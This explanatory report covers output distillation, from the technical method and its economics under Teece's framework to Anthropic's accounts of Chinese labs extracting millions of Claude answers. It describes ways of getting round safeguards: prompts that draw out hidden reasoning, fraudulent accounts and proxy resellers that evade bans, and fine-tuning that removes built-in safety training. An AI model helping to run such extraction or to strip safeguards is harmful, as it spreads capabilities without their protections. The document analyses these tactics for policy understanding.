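# How fear of distillation shapes frontier labs' openness and safety practices

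## Training one model on another's answers

Distillation is a method of training one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers first used it to turn large, slow models into small ones that cost less to run, but a company can also use it to copy a rival's model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other frontier labs, the companies with the most capable AI models, sell access to those models through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. Training another model on those answers is called output distillation. The customer doesn't need access to the teacher's weights, the billions of numbers set during its training.

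### From probabilities to text

The name goes back to three researchers at Google, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They started from the fact that a classifier puts out more than its best guess. Given a photograph of a BMW, a good one assigns a very small probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". Those ratios among the wrong answers carry information about how the model generalises, and a plain label reading "BMW" throws it away. So they trained the student to reproduce the teacher's whole list of probabilities. To make the small ones count, they flattened the list with a temperature *T*, where *z* is the raw score the network computes for each class:

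$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At temperature *T* = 1, the model gives its ordinary output. A higher *T* spreads the probability more evenly. The student trains at the same high temperature, and its training objective includes a second, more lightly weighted term that rewards the correct label.

On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. Training the smaller network to match the large one's probabilities as well reduced its errors to 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data. After they corrected a single bias term, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" when looking at other digits.

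A language model does the same kind of classification over and over, choosing the next word (strictly a token, a word or a piece of one) from a vocabulary. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, carried the idea over to machine translation and set two versions side by side. In the first, the student matches the teacher's probabilities *q* with its own probabilities *p* at each position, over every word *k* in the vocabulary:

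$$L_{\text{distribution}} = -\sum_k q(k)\,\log p(k)$$

In the second, the teacher simply writes a text, and the student trains on it as if a person had written it. At each position the loss depends only on the probability the student gave to the word *y* that the teacher actually wrote:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\log p(y)$$

Both losses are summed over every position in the answer. To see how they differ, suppose the vocabulary has only three words, the text so far is "The soup is", the teacher's probabilities for the next word are as below, and the teacher happens to write "hot".

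| | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| warm | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| cold | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Loss against the full distribution | | 1.12 | 0.90 |
| Loss on the written word "hot" | | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Student B agrees with the teacher exactly, and 0.90 is the lowest loss any student could reach here. Student A has "warm" and "cold" swapped. This mistake raises the first loss, but the second is the same for both students because it depends only on "hot".

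The information is still in the text, but it takes more text to recover it. If the teacher completed the same sentence a thousand times, it would write "hot" about 600 times, "warm" 300 and "cold" 100, and the average text loss would settle at 1.12 for A and 0.90 for B. In practice a distiller asks many different questions a few times each and relies on the student to generalise across them, which can work well. Kim and Rush took a single translation of each sentence from their teacher. For German and English, that translation held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability. Yet on English to German, students trained on such translations did better than students trained to match the teacher's word probabilities, and on Thai to English they did about as well. These were small translation networks, very different from a modern chatbot, but the result suggests that hiding a model's probabilities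 may not protect it from copying.

Most labs hide their models' token probabilities. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) notes that APIs widely returned these probabilities early on and that many providers have since restricted them because of the risk of extraction. The newsletter Interconnects, in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, argues that the technical method of 2015 is impossible through an API, and that what people now call distillation is better described as synthetic data, text from a stronger model that serves as training material. Both older versions survive in research. *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* (2026) still sorts translation methods into the same two families, those that match the teacher's probabilities and those that train on its text. The second family is the relevant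 one for a rival with only API access. It also lets the distiller collect the text first and train later, without further access to the teacher.

### The steps

A distiller's prompts determine what the student can learn. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026), a test of defences against distillation, used 10,000 prompts: 3,000 mathematics problems, 3,000 programming tasks and 4,000 open-ended requests. Good prompts are hard to produce in bulk, so Libon and colleagues measure an attacker's resources with two budgets, one for distinct prompts and one for API calls. An attacker with more calls than prompts can ask the same question again when the first answer is wrong.

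The next step is to collect and filter the answers. The fullest public description comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that distilled its own reasoning model, R1, into smaller ones. For *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled several answers to each reasoning prompt and kept only the correct ones. They also dropped reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which they added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. The examples averaged about 5,400 tokens each, for a total of roughly 4.3 billion.

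The last step is fine-tuning, or further training of a model that already works. The distiller takes an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and trains it on the prompt-answer pairs with the text loss above. DeepSeek used Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba and Llama models from Meta. Much of the student's ability, including its grammar and most of its knowledge of the world, therefore comes from its earlier training. According to Interconnects, however, researchers have seen many cases where a particular teacher's outputs made the student worse because of subtle interactions within the data.

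### Answers, reasoning and grades

The simplest training data a teacher model can supply is a finished answer, such as a translation, a working program, or a polite email. The student model learns both the content and the style of the answer.

A reasoning trace, the working a model writes before its final answer, gives the student more to learn from because it shows how the teacher broke the problem up. When Jiang removed the reasoning from the teacher's answers, the student's score on a mathematics test fell from 67.8% to 31.4%, though its programming did not get worse. Many labs now summarise or hide their models' traces. A distiller can try to get round this by asking the model to write out the reasoning behind an answer it has already given. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes such requests among the campaigns it attributes to three Chinese labs.

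Grades are the third kind, and they serve a different sort of training. In reinforcement learning the student writes its own attempts at a problem, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* sets out one common form. The model answers each question 16 times, and each attempt *i* gets an advantage that compares its reward *r* with those of the whole group:

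$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If four attempts score 1 and twelve score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each good attempt then has an advantage of +1.73 and each bad one −0.58, so training pushes the model towards the good attempts and away from the bad ones.

A simple check can supply the reward for a sum or a program but not for an essay, where a strong model's judgement is useful. DeepSeek's researchers used another of their own models, V3, to compare pairs of answers. They ran each comparison four times with the answers in random order, averaged the results and kept only the pairs with a clear winner. They then used the resulting 66,000 pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers.

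A competitor could buy such verdicts through another company's API, and Anthropic also reports requests of this kind, in which Claude graded answers against a list of criteria. Whether this counts as output distillation depends partly on the definition, because the student trains on its own text and only the score comes from the teacher. It also saves the competitor less than one might expect. Interconnects points out that the student still has to generate its own attempts, which takes most of the computing power in reinforcement learning.

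### Stolen weights and in-house copies

Output distillation produces only an approximation of a model, whereas stealing the weights gives the thief the complete model, ready to run. A distiller starts with text from the model and still needs a base model, computing power and the skill to train it. Ordinary computer security guards the weights, but a lab can't keep its model's answers secret in the same way because it sells them.

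Training on another lab's answers also differs from what labs do with their own models. Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" and says that frontier labs routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. A lab that distils its own model has access to the full probabilities and the hidden reasoning, so it can use either loss. Such students can be very good. Interconnects says that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes much of that lead to distillation from unreleased versions of Opus.

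Labs call distillation illicit when it is done without the provider's permission. Providers' terms commonly forbid customers from using answers to build competing models, and in this report, a distillation campaign means organised, large-scale collection of answers in breach of such terms. There is a grey area because people post chatbot answers on the web, and any lab that trains on web pages will take in some of them without having asked for them.

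### Safety inside the model and around it

A lab can build protections into a model through safety training, which changes the model's behaviour so that, for example, it refuses to explain how to make a bomb. It can also add external safeguards, which are separate systems such as account checks, monitoring, and classifiers that screen requests and answers.

DeepSeek measured R1's safety with and without its external safety system, which few labs do in public. In DeepSeek's own service, software checks each request against a list of risky keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation and a list of safety standards to V3, and the service uses V3's verdict to decide whether to withdraw the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a test on 1,120 sensitive questions, half in Chinese and half in English. R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of them on its own and 8.5% with the external system. Part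 of that improvement came from outright refusals, as the share of rejected questions rose from 5.6% to 27.3%.

Anyone who downloads R1 gets the 25.2% model unless they build their own control system. They can also weaken what safety training it has. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version published in Nature, the same team (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) warned that further fine-tuning could compromise a public model's built-in protections.

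Output distillation raises a similar problem, because the student cannot inherit a classifier that runs on the teacher's servers. Whether it inherits the teacher's safety training is less clear, because a student can learn from refusals as it does from any other text, but the distiller may not keep them among the training examples. Anthropic asserts that illicit copies are unlikely to retain the safeguards, a prediction that experiments can test.

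### Alpaca and the dispute over DeepSeek R1

Cheap copying drew wide attention in March 2023, when Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford University released *Alpaca*. They started with 175 tasks and answers written by people and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to expand the set to 52,000 in the same style, for under $500 in API fees. They then fine-tuned the smallest of Meta's LLaMA models, with 7 billion parameters, in three hours on eight processors, for under $100. In a blind comparison with text-davinci-003, Alpaca won 90 times and lost 89.

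The test was modest. Five of the student authors judged the answers, and the tasks were single requests involving things like email and social media, where fluent writing matters a lot. Alpaca also got facts wrong, including the capital of Tanzania. The team restricted it to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited competing models. Their public demonstration had a content filter, but they acknowledged that people could circumvent it by training their own model. They later took the demonstration down, citing hosting costs and the filter's inadequacies.

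The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem* quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who argued that a company offering wide access to its model lets competitors nearly clone it. If the courts stopped competitors from selling the clones, he added, the clones would turn up on file-sharing networks. According to Interconnects, American academics worried about the terms of service in 2022 and 2023, but the worry faded in 2024 when no provider acted against the smaller model builders.

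DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 revived fears of distillation. R1 was open-weight and rivalled OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and DeepSeek said it had cost a fraction as much. Technology stocks lost almost $1 trillion in a day. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed to be linked to DeepSeek drawing large amounts of data through OpenAI's API the previous autumn. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, spoke of "substantial evidence" but gave no details. OpenAI was more careful, telling Axios for *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025) that it was reviewing indications that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models".

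DeepSeek answered in September, when R1 went through peer review. Its researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. They conceded that the base model had been trained on web pages. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models, so the base model may have acquired knowledge from them indirectly.

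The researchers also took a small Qwen mathematics model from August 2024, a month before o1 appeared, and trained it by reinforcement learning alone. It solved 22.3% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, against 7.9% for the ordinary version. So a model can learn to reason better without o1's traces. That makes DeepSeek's account plausible, but it doesn't show how the company trained R1, which scored 79.8% in the same competition. Lewis Tunstall, a referee from the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that one could not be 100% sure, but that other labs' replications suggested the recipe was good enough without OpenAI's examples. DeepSeek has not published the training data that might settle the matter.

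OpenAI offered no proof of its claim against DeepSeek in January 2025, but it did say that its countermeasures against copying included "a careful process for which frontier capabilities to include in released models", in a statement quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI claims DeepSeek used its model to train cheaper alternative*.

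## When an innovator keeps the profit from its invention

A lab that withholds a capability for fear of copying gives up some sales now to protect others later. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much of the lab's profit a copy would take. The economist David Teece set out a widely used framework for this question in his 1986 article "Profiting from Technological Innovation", where he asked why companies that invent a product so often lose the market to companies that follow them.

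### Teece's framework

*Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, Teece's revised version of the article, begins with the CAT scanner, which makes cross-sectional pictures of the body. The scanner came out of research by Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British company EMI, which introduced it in the United States in 1973. It was far more complicated than most hospital equipment, so hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI could not easily provide. Once it was on sale, competitors could also take it apart and copy its main features. Two of them, General Electric and Technicare, already had experience selling medical equipment and a reputation for good service. General Electric was taking orders by 1976, and by 1978 EMI had lost its lead. In 1979, the year Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, the collapse of its scanner business drove EMI into a takeover.

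Besides copying, EMI was hurt by a 1977 American rule on expensive hospital equipment, which shrank the whole market. But Teece thinks EMI could probably have done much better by partnering with a company like Siemens, which had the skills EMI lacked. EMI earned royalties on its patents, but most of the profit went to other companies.

Teece's explanation starts with the appropriability regime, the technical and legal conditions that determine how easily others can copy an innovation. The regime is tight for the formula of Coca-Cola, which the company can keep secret while selling the drink. It is loose for the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best use of limited resources, because anyone who reads a description can use it. Know-how that people can pass on only by demonstrating it is harder to copy than know-how they can write down. Patents give limited protection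 because competitors can often design around them at modest cost.

An innovator's profit also depends on when a dominant design emerges. In a young industry, companies sell very different versions of a product until one version wins, as the Douglas DC-3 did among airliners. After that, they compete mainly on price. If copying is easy, a follower can modify the pioneer's product before the dominant design emerges and end up with the winning version. De Havilland's Comet entered airline service years before Boeing's 707, but it had technical and commercial flaws, and the company had committed too much to production to change course.

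The last part of the framework is complementary assets, which are the things a firm needs besides the innovation to earn money from it. Teece sorts them by how closely they are tied to the innovation.

- Generic assets have many other uses. Most of the equipment in a running-shoe factory is generic.
- Specialised assets involve dependence in one direction, either of the asset on the innovation or of the innovation on the asset.
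- Cospecialised assets involve dependence in both directions. Mazda's rotary engine needed special repair shops, and those shops needed the engine.

An innovator can rent a generic asset because many suppliers offer it. Specialised assets are harder to rent, since the supplier has to spend money on something that will be worthless if the deal fails. Teece therefore advises a company with tight protection against copying to license its invention if it needs only generic assets, and a company with loose protection to own the specialised assets it needs if it can afford to. Even with the right strategy, an innovator can lose most of the profit when copying is easy and another company controls a scarce asset, such as the only good distribution network.

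### Lead time, secrecy and patents

Teece's doubts about patents have support from a large survey of American research managers. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, asked 650 of them, in 130 lines of manufacturing business, how well various methods protected the advantage from an innovation. The scale ran from 1, not at all effective, to 7, very effective. These were the average scores:

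| Method | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, to prevent copying | 4.33 | 3.52 |
| Secrecy | 3.57 | 4.31 |
| Lead time | 5.41 | 5.11 |
| Cutting costs quickly through experience | 5.09 | 5.02 |
| Sales and service | 5.59 | 4.55 |

Lead time, the period in which an innovator sells something that no rival can yet match, did better than patents for both products and processes. Secrecy did better than patents only for processes. Levin and colleagues suggest that this is because a company can hide a production method inside its factory, but it wants customers to see and buy a new product, and competitors can buy it too. A later survey of American industrial research, which Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh published in 2000, also found that companies relied more on lead time and secrecy than on patents.

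Patents worked best in the chemical industries, probably because it is easy to show that two molecules are identical. It is much harder to show that parts of two complex systems do the same job in the same way. Managers in the computer industry rated product patents only 3.4.

The survey is a limited guide to AI because it recorded opinions and covered only publicly traded manufacturers, which left out most start-ups. Levin and colleagues thought patents might matter more to small new companies because they can't easily build up sales and service.

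In *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, Teece (2018) returned to the framework and judged that protection is often quite weak for digital businesses. He also extended the framework from single products to ecosystems, groups of companies whose products depend on one another. Profit in an ecosystem tends to go to whoever controls the bottleneck, which can move. A company may even subsidise its own technology, as Google does in its mobile ecosystem, where it earns its money from advertising linked to searches.

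Teece counts AI as an "enabling technology", meaning one that companies in many industries can build further inventions on. Pioneers of such technologies usually keep only a tiny part of the value. The British glassmaker Pilkington introduced the float process in 1959, and by 1974 the process had cut the cost of making flat glass by about 75%. Pilkington had strong patents, but it couldn't build factories worldwide by itself, so it licensed the process for 6% of revenues, and most of the benefit went to other manufacturers and their customers. A lab that sells its model to every industry through an API is in a similar position, because it cannot own the complementary assets in all those industries.

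### Why selling answers is different

In *Old Moats for New Models* (2024), the economists Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj applied Teece's framework to generative AI and found patents of little use for protecting frontier models. Google's researchers had published the transformer, the basic design of modern language models, in 2017, and universities teach the science behind it. But a lab can keep its weights, training data and fine-tuning methods secret, and people learn much of the skill of training through practice. The economists therefore called the appropriability regime tight for the time being. They didn't expect this to keep new companies out for long, because engineers change jobs and secrets leak.

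Azoulay and colleagues used the leak of Meta's Llama model as a test. In early 2023 Meta began taking requests for access to Llama, and about a week later its weights appeared on the forum 4chan. By the end of the year, start-ups and academic groups had based 30% of their new language models on Llama or its direct descendants, including Alpaca. Yet customers kept adopting the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that complementary assets would protect the leading companies better than secrecy could, and that a few large firms would probably dominate the industry.

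Output distillation creates a leak even if nobody steals anything and no engineer leaves. In the terms of the 1987 survey, a lab's training method is a process, which it can keep inside the company, while its models' answers are the product.

With most products, a competitor who buys one still has to work out how to make it. Teece gives the example of petrochemical companies that license a process but remain the only source of the catalyst. A chemist can analyse the catalyst's structure without discovering how to produce it. A model's answers are more revealing because they can serve directly as training data. The distiller doesn't need to know how the lab trained its model, or even to use the same design for the new one.

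A lab also discloses more as it sells more. It can disclose less by serving fewer people or by making its answers less informative, as some labs do when they hide reasoning traces, but either choice makes the product less useful to honest customers too. The law has so far done little to ease this conflict between secrecy and sales.

### What an imitator can rent

Azoulay and colleagues list six complementary assets for a frontier model: computing capacity, the systems that run the model for customers, safety and governance, benchmarks, training data, and improvement from user feedback. A lab that sells to businesses also needs products such as coding tools, contracts with large companies, and customers' trust. An imitator with a good copy of the model would find some of these assets much easier to rent than others.

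Computing capacity is close to a generic asset, since cloud companies rent it to anyone who can pay, but acquiring enough of it is difficult. In early 2024 Meta planned to have 350,000 Nvidia H100 processors by the end of the year, which Azoulay and colleagues valued at about $10 billion at retail prices. A distiller can start with someone else's open-weight model and pay only for fine-tuning. If it then publishes the student model's weights, customers can arrange their own computing, and the distiller avoids most of the cost of serving them.

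A lab can rent access to a coding product when an independent company owns it. Anysphere, for example, owns the coding tool Cursor. A November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party mentioned Anysphere's use of Chinese models. A Chinese lab can reach programmers through such a tool without building one, but it can't do so through a tool that a competing lab owns, such as OpenAI's Codex.

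The report also examined the delivery company DoorDash and the rental platform Airbnb, which already have customers. If they put a Chinese model behind their own services, its developer benefits from customer relationships that it would have struggled to build itself. Winning a contract with a large American company directly would be much harder.

Companies have long borrowed trust from established partners, and an imitator can do the same. Teece cites a contract with IBM that gave the young Microsoft "instant credibility". A Chinese model can gain trust in a similar way when an American company builds it into a product, because the user sees the American brand. The House Homeland Security Committee complains that companies can rename a model and put it in other products without disclosing where it came from. An imitator could lose this borrowed trust if buyers or regulators began to insist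 on knowing a model's origin.

Safety work is a complementary asset partly because it helps win trust. Azoulay and colleagues note that it may also satisfy regulators, and that strict safety rules could strengthen the companies that already lead. Distillation doesn't copy external safeguards. Whether this protects the provider's profit depends on how many customers will pay for safeguards when a cheaper model comes without them.

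The value of user feedback is uncertain. A lab can use people's corrections and ratings to improve its model, which should attract more users and more feedback. Azoulay and colleagues thought it too early to say whether this would give large providers a lasting advantage. A distiller may also get some of the benefit, since the teacher model's answers already reflect the feedback.

### A worked example

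A simple formula, with invented figures, can show how lead time and complementary assets affect profit. Suppose a lab spends *R* = 1,000 to develop a model that it can sell for *T* = 12 months before it becomes obsolete. The model earns a margin of *m* = 150 a month until a rival matches it after a lead time of *L* months. From then on, the lab keeps only a share *s* of that margin:

$$\text{Profit} = mL + sm(T-L) - R$$

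The share *s* is larger if the lab has strong complementary assets or if the copy is not quite as good as the original.

| Situation | *L* | *m* | *s* | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow imitation | 6 | 150 | 0.3 | +170 |
| Fast imitation | 3 | 150 | 0.3 | −145 |
| Fast imitation, stronger complementary assets | 3 | 150 | 0.6 | +260 |
| Fast imitation, with a defence against copying | 5 | 142.5 | 0.3 | about +12 |
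| Weights published at once | 0 | 150 | 0.3 | −460 |
| Weights published at once, stronger complementary assets | 0 | 150 | 0.6 | +80 |

If the rival takes six months to copy the invention, the lab earns 150 a month until then and 45 a month for the next six months. Its total is 1,170, or 170 after development costs. If the rival needs only three months, the lab loses money. But if the lab also keeps twice the share after being copied, it earns more than it did with slow imitation.

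The defence could be, for example, hiding reasoning traces or checking accounts more strictly. It delays the rival by two months but puts off some customers, which costs the lab 5% of its margin. In this example, it turns a loss into a very small profit. The lab would still do better with the defence than without it at a cost of up to 19% of the margin, but above about 6% the model would lose money overall.

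Under the same formula, one extra month of lead time is worth *m*(1 − *s*), which is 105 when the lab keeps 30% of its margin after imitation and 60 when it keeps 60%. A company with strong complementary assets therefore has less reason to defend itself. The same defence stops being worthwhile once *s* passes roughly 0.74, and at 0.9 it would reduce profit from 665 to about 610.

We would therefore expect a company with weak protection and weak complementary assets to keep its model closed and accept some cost to guard it, because it depends on its lead time. A company with strong complementary assets can afford to publish, but it may still earn less by doing so. At *s* = 0.6, the lab makes 80 if it publishes at once and 260 if it stays closed and a rival catches up after three months. To make up the difference, publishing has to bring in at least 180 in some other way, for example through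 more sales of a related product.

The cost of publishing, *mL*(1 − *s*), is also zero when *L* is zero. A follower with no lead can therefore publish at no cost, whatever its complementary assets. It still has to recover its development costs, which will be lower if it has copied part of the work.

These lead times are short by the standards of manufacturing. Levin and colleagues asked how long a competitor would need to duplicate a major unpatented new product, and the typical answer was under a year in only 25 of 129 lines of business. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American lab reported in September 2026 that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview as too dangerous five months earlier. The comparison covers only one ability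 and doesn't show how much of Zhipu's progress came from copying.

In one respect, the formula understates how much openness reduces profit, because published weights give rivals an exact copy and would probably lower *s* as well as *L*. It also measures only the company's profit. Levin and colleagues warned that stronger protection does not always produce more innovation, since inventors often build on each other's work. They thought the rapid progress in semiconductors in the 1950s and 1960s might have been impossible if companies could have strongly protected each advance.

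### Why some labs publish their weights

Meta fits the prediction well. It earned its money from social networks, so it had less to lose from openness than a company that mainly sold access to a model. In 2024 the economist Azoulay and two fellow economists suggested several ways a large company could gain from openness. Outside developers would improve the model for free, a common standard would help the company sell services built on it, and researchers who wanted others to use their work would be easier to hire. An essay Meta published that July supported at least some of these reasons. Azoulay and colleagues doubted that Meta's openness would last, and pointed out that Google had at times tightened its control over Android, its nominally open phone system.

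Meta's earlier behaviour shows that profit is not the only consideration. In 2022 it withheld the weights of its largest language model, a decision Azoulay and colleagues attribute to concern about misuse. It adopted openness as an explicit strategy only after the Llama leak.

The openness of Chinese labs is harder to explain. DeepSeek and Zhipu have nothing like Meta's social networks to fall back on, so a simple reading of Teece implies that they should keep their models closed. They may have published them partly because they were behind the frontier. A lab in that position has little lead to lose, and publishing can win it users it could not reach by selling access.

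State funding also changes the calculation. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, leading Chinese developers are losing a lot of money and stay in business with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have written about combining cheap exports with lasting dependence on Chinese technology. The committee's chairmen, who want American companies to use American models, read these statements in the most threatening way. Still, if a government pays part of *R* and values influence more than profit, a lab can publish a model even when doing so would ruin an ordinary company.

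The report says that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. The theory would predict these changes for companies that have gained users and now compare less unfavourably with the leaders. Politics alone could also explain them.

### American companies and Chinese models

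The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses are adopting these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American systems. It also found that the United States has no open-weight alternative that can compete on both price and performance. The theory could explain that gap, since the leading American labs have the longest lead times and so would lose the most by publishing.

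Much of the benefit goes to companies that own complementary assets, as Teece's framework predicts. DoorDash has restaurants, couriers and customers, and a language model is one of many things it needs. If several models are good enough, it can choose the cheapest and keep the savings. This puts pressure on American labs' prices whether or not the Chinese developers distilled American models. The committee believes much of their progress came from distillation, but an equally good model developed independently would have the same effect on prices.

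The committee says that much of the use is hard to track, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path*, which argues the case of the open-source software organisation Mozilla, cites Mozilla's estimate that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but bring in about 4% of the revenue. If both figures are right, closed models earn about twelve times as much for the same amount of work. Mozilla has an interest in showing that open models are widely used. Low revenue also doesn't necessarily mean low value, because a company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines may pay the developer nothing.

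Even so, the estimate suggests that cheap alternatives have not yet taken most of the closed labs' income. Customers may value the products, contracts and support that come with a closed model, or the closed models may still be better at the work for which customers pay most. The first advantage could let a lab survive having its model copied, but a lab that relies on the second has to keep its models better than the alternatives.

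## The case for guarding model outputs

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reported that outsiders were collecting their models' answers on a large scale, and the White House and three American security agencies took up the complaint. They argue that the harm from this copying extends beyond the labs' profits.

### Research costs, safeguards and chips

The commercial argument is that distillation makes it harder for labs to recover what they spend on research. Just Security points out that American labs spend billions on computing power for training and try to earn the money back through subscriptions and API fees. A distiller pays for the answers but not for the failed experiments and training runs that made them possible, so it can charge less and still make a profit. If rivals distill each new model within months, investors have less reason to fund the next one.

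Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, made a similar case in an April 2026 memo. He wrote that distillation campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He also acknowledged that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Even an imperfect copy can take sales, but Anthropic's reports on the campaigns include no estimate of its lost sales, so they provide evidence of copying without showing commercial damage.

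The safety argument is that copying spreads a model's abilities without its external safeguards, which stay on the provider's servers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in the company's own research, a model distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the training exchanges contained little about those subjects. Anthropic says this happens because the distilled model picks up general reasoning, which helps with almost any task. This would make dangerous abilities much harder to contain, but Anthropic gives no details of the experiment. The safety argument also depends on how much of the original model's safety training the copy loses.

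The third concern is that distillation weakens export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that put the American share of the world's high-end AI computing at about 74% and China's at 14%. Distillation makes that advantage less valuable because a Chinese lab that trains on an American model's answers benefits from computing the American lab has already done. Anthropic thinks distillation also misleads people about whether the controls work. When a Chinese lab with few chips releases a strong model, observers conclude that the controls have failed, but Anthropic says such progress depends "in significant part" on American models.

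Anthropic also argues that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, and counts this as another reason to restrict them. This is in tension with the claim that distillation undermines the controls. Both claims can be partly true, since a distiller skips much of the research but still has to train and run its own model. How far distillation weakens the controls depends on how much computing it saves, which Anthropic doesn't estimate.

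### Sixteen million exchanges

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic did not define "exchange", but it presumably means one request and its answer.

| Lab | Exchanges | What it sought | Basis for naming the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for reinforcement learning, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
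| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use in long, multi-step tasks | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

DeepSeek, the company at the centre of the 2025 dispute, accounted for less than 1% of the total. Its 150,000 exchanges were also few compared with the about 800,000 examples it used to distil R1 into smaller models. In some of the exchanges, DeepSeek asked Claude for acceptable ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted the answers to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

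Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours. Copying can therefore begin almost as soon as a model goes on sale. The lab's lead still lasts longer than a day, because MiniMax had to train its own model on Claude's answers.

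These labs could not open accounts themselves because Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. According to Anthropic, they used proxy resellers, which sell access to a model through accounts they control and hide the real user from the provider. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. The accounts were spread across Anthropic's API and several cloud platforms, and when Anthropic banned one, another took its place.

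The distillation was hard to spot partly because the accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each (16 million across 24,000 accounts), which a busy programmer could reach in normal use. The requests could look ordinary too. Anthropic's example asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Anyone might send that once, but Anthropic describes variations arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the leading American labs, acknowledges that each common method of collecting reasoning also has harmless uses.

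### Seven labs and much larger numbers

By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese labs. It gave counts for five of them:

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
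| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

Anthropic had already complained about Alibaba in a June letter to two senators. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that in the letter Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so adding the two counts could count some exchanges twice. Either the campaign grew rapidly after the letter or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

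In the period covered by the letter, each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day. At the campaign's peak, Anthropic counted nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A rate that high is much easier to notice, although an AI agent that sends a new request at every step of a task can also generate a lot of traffic. Alibaba's requests included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Anthropic says the results helped train three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another pool.

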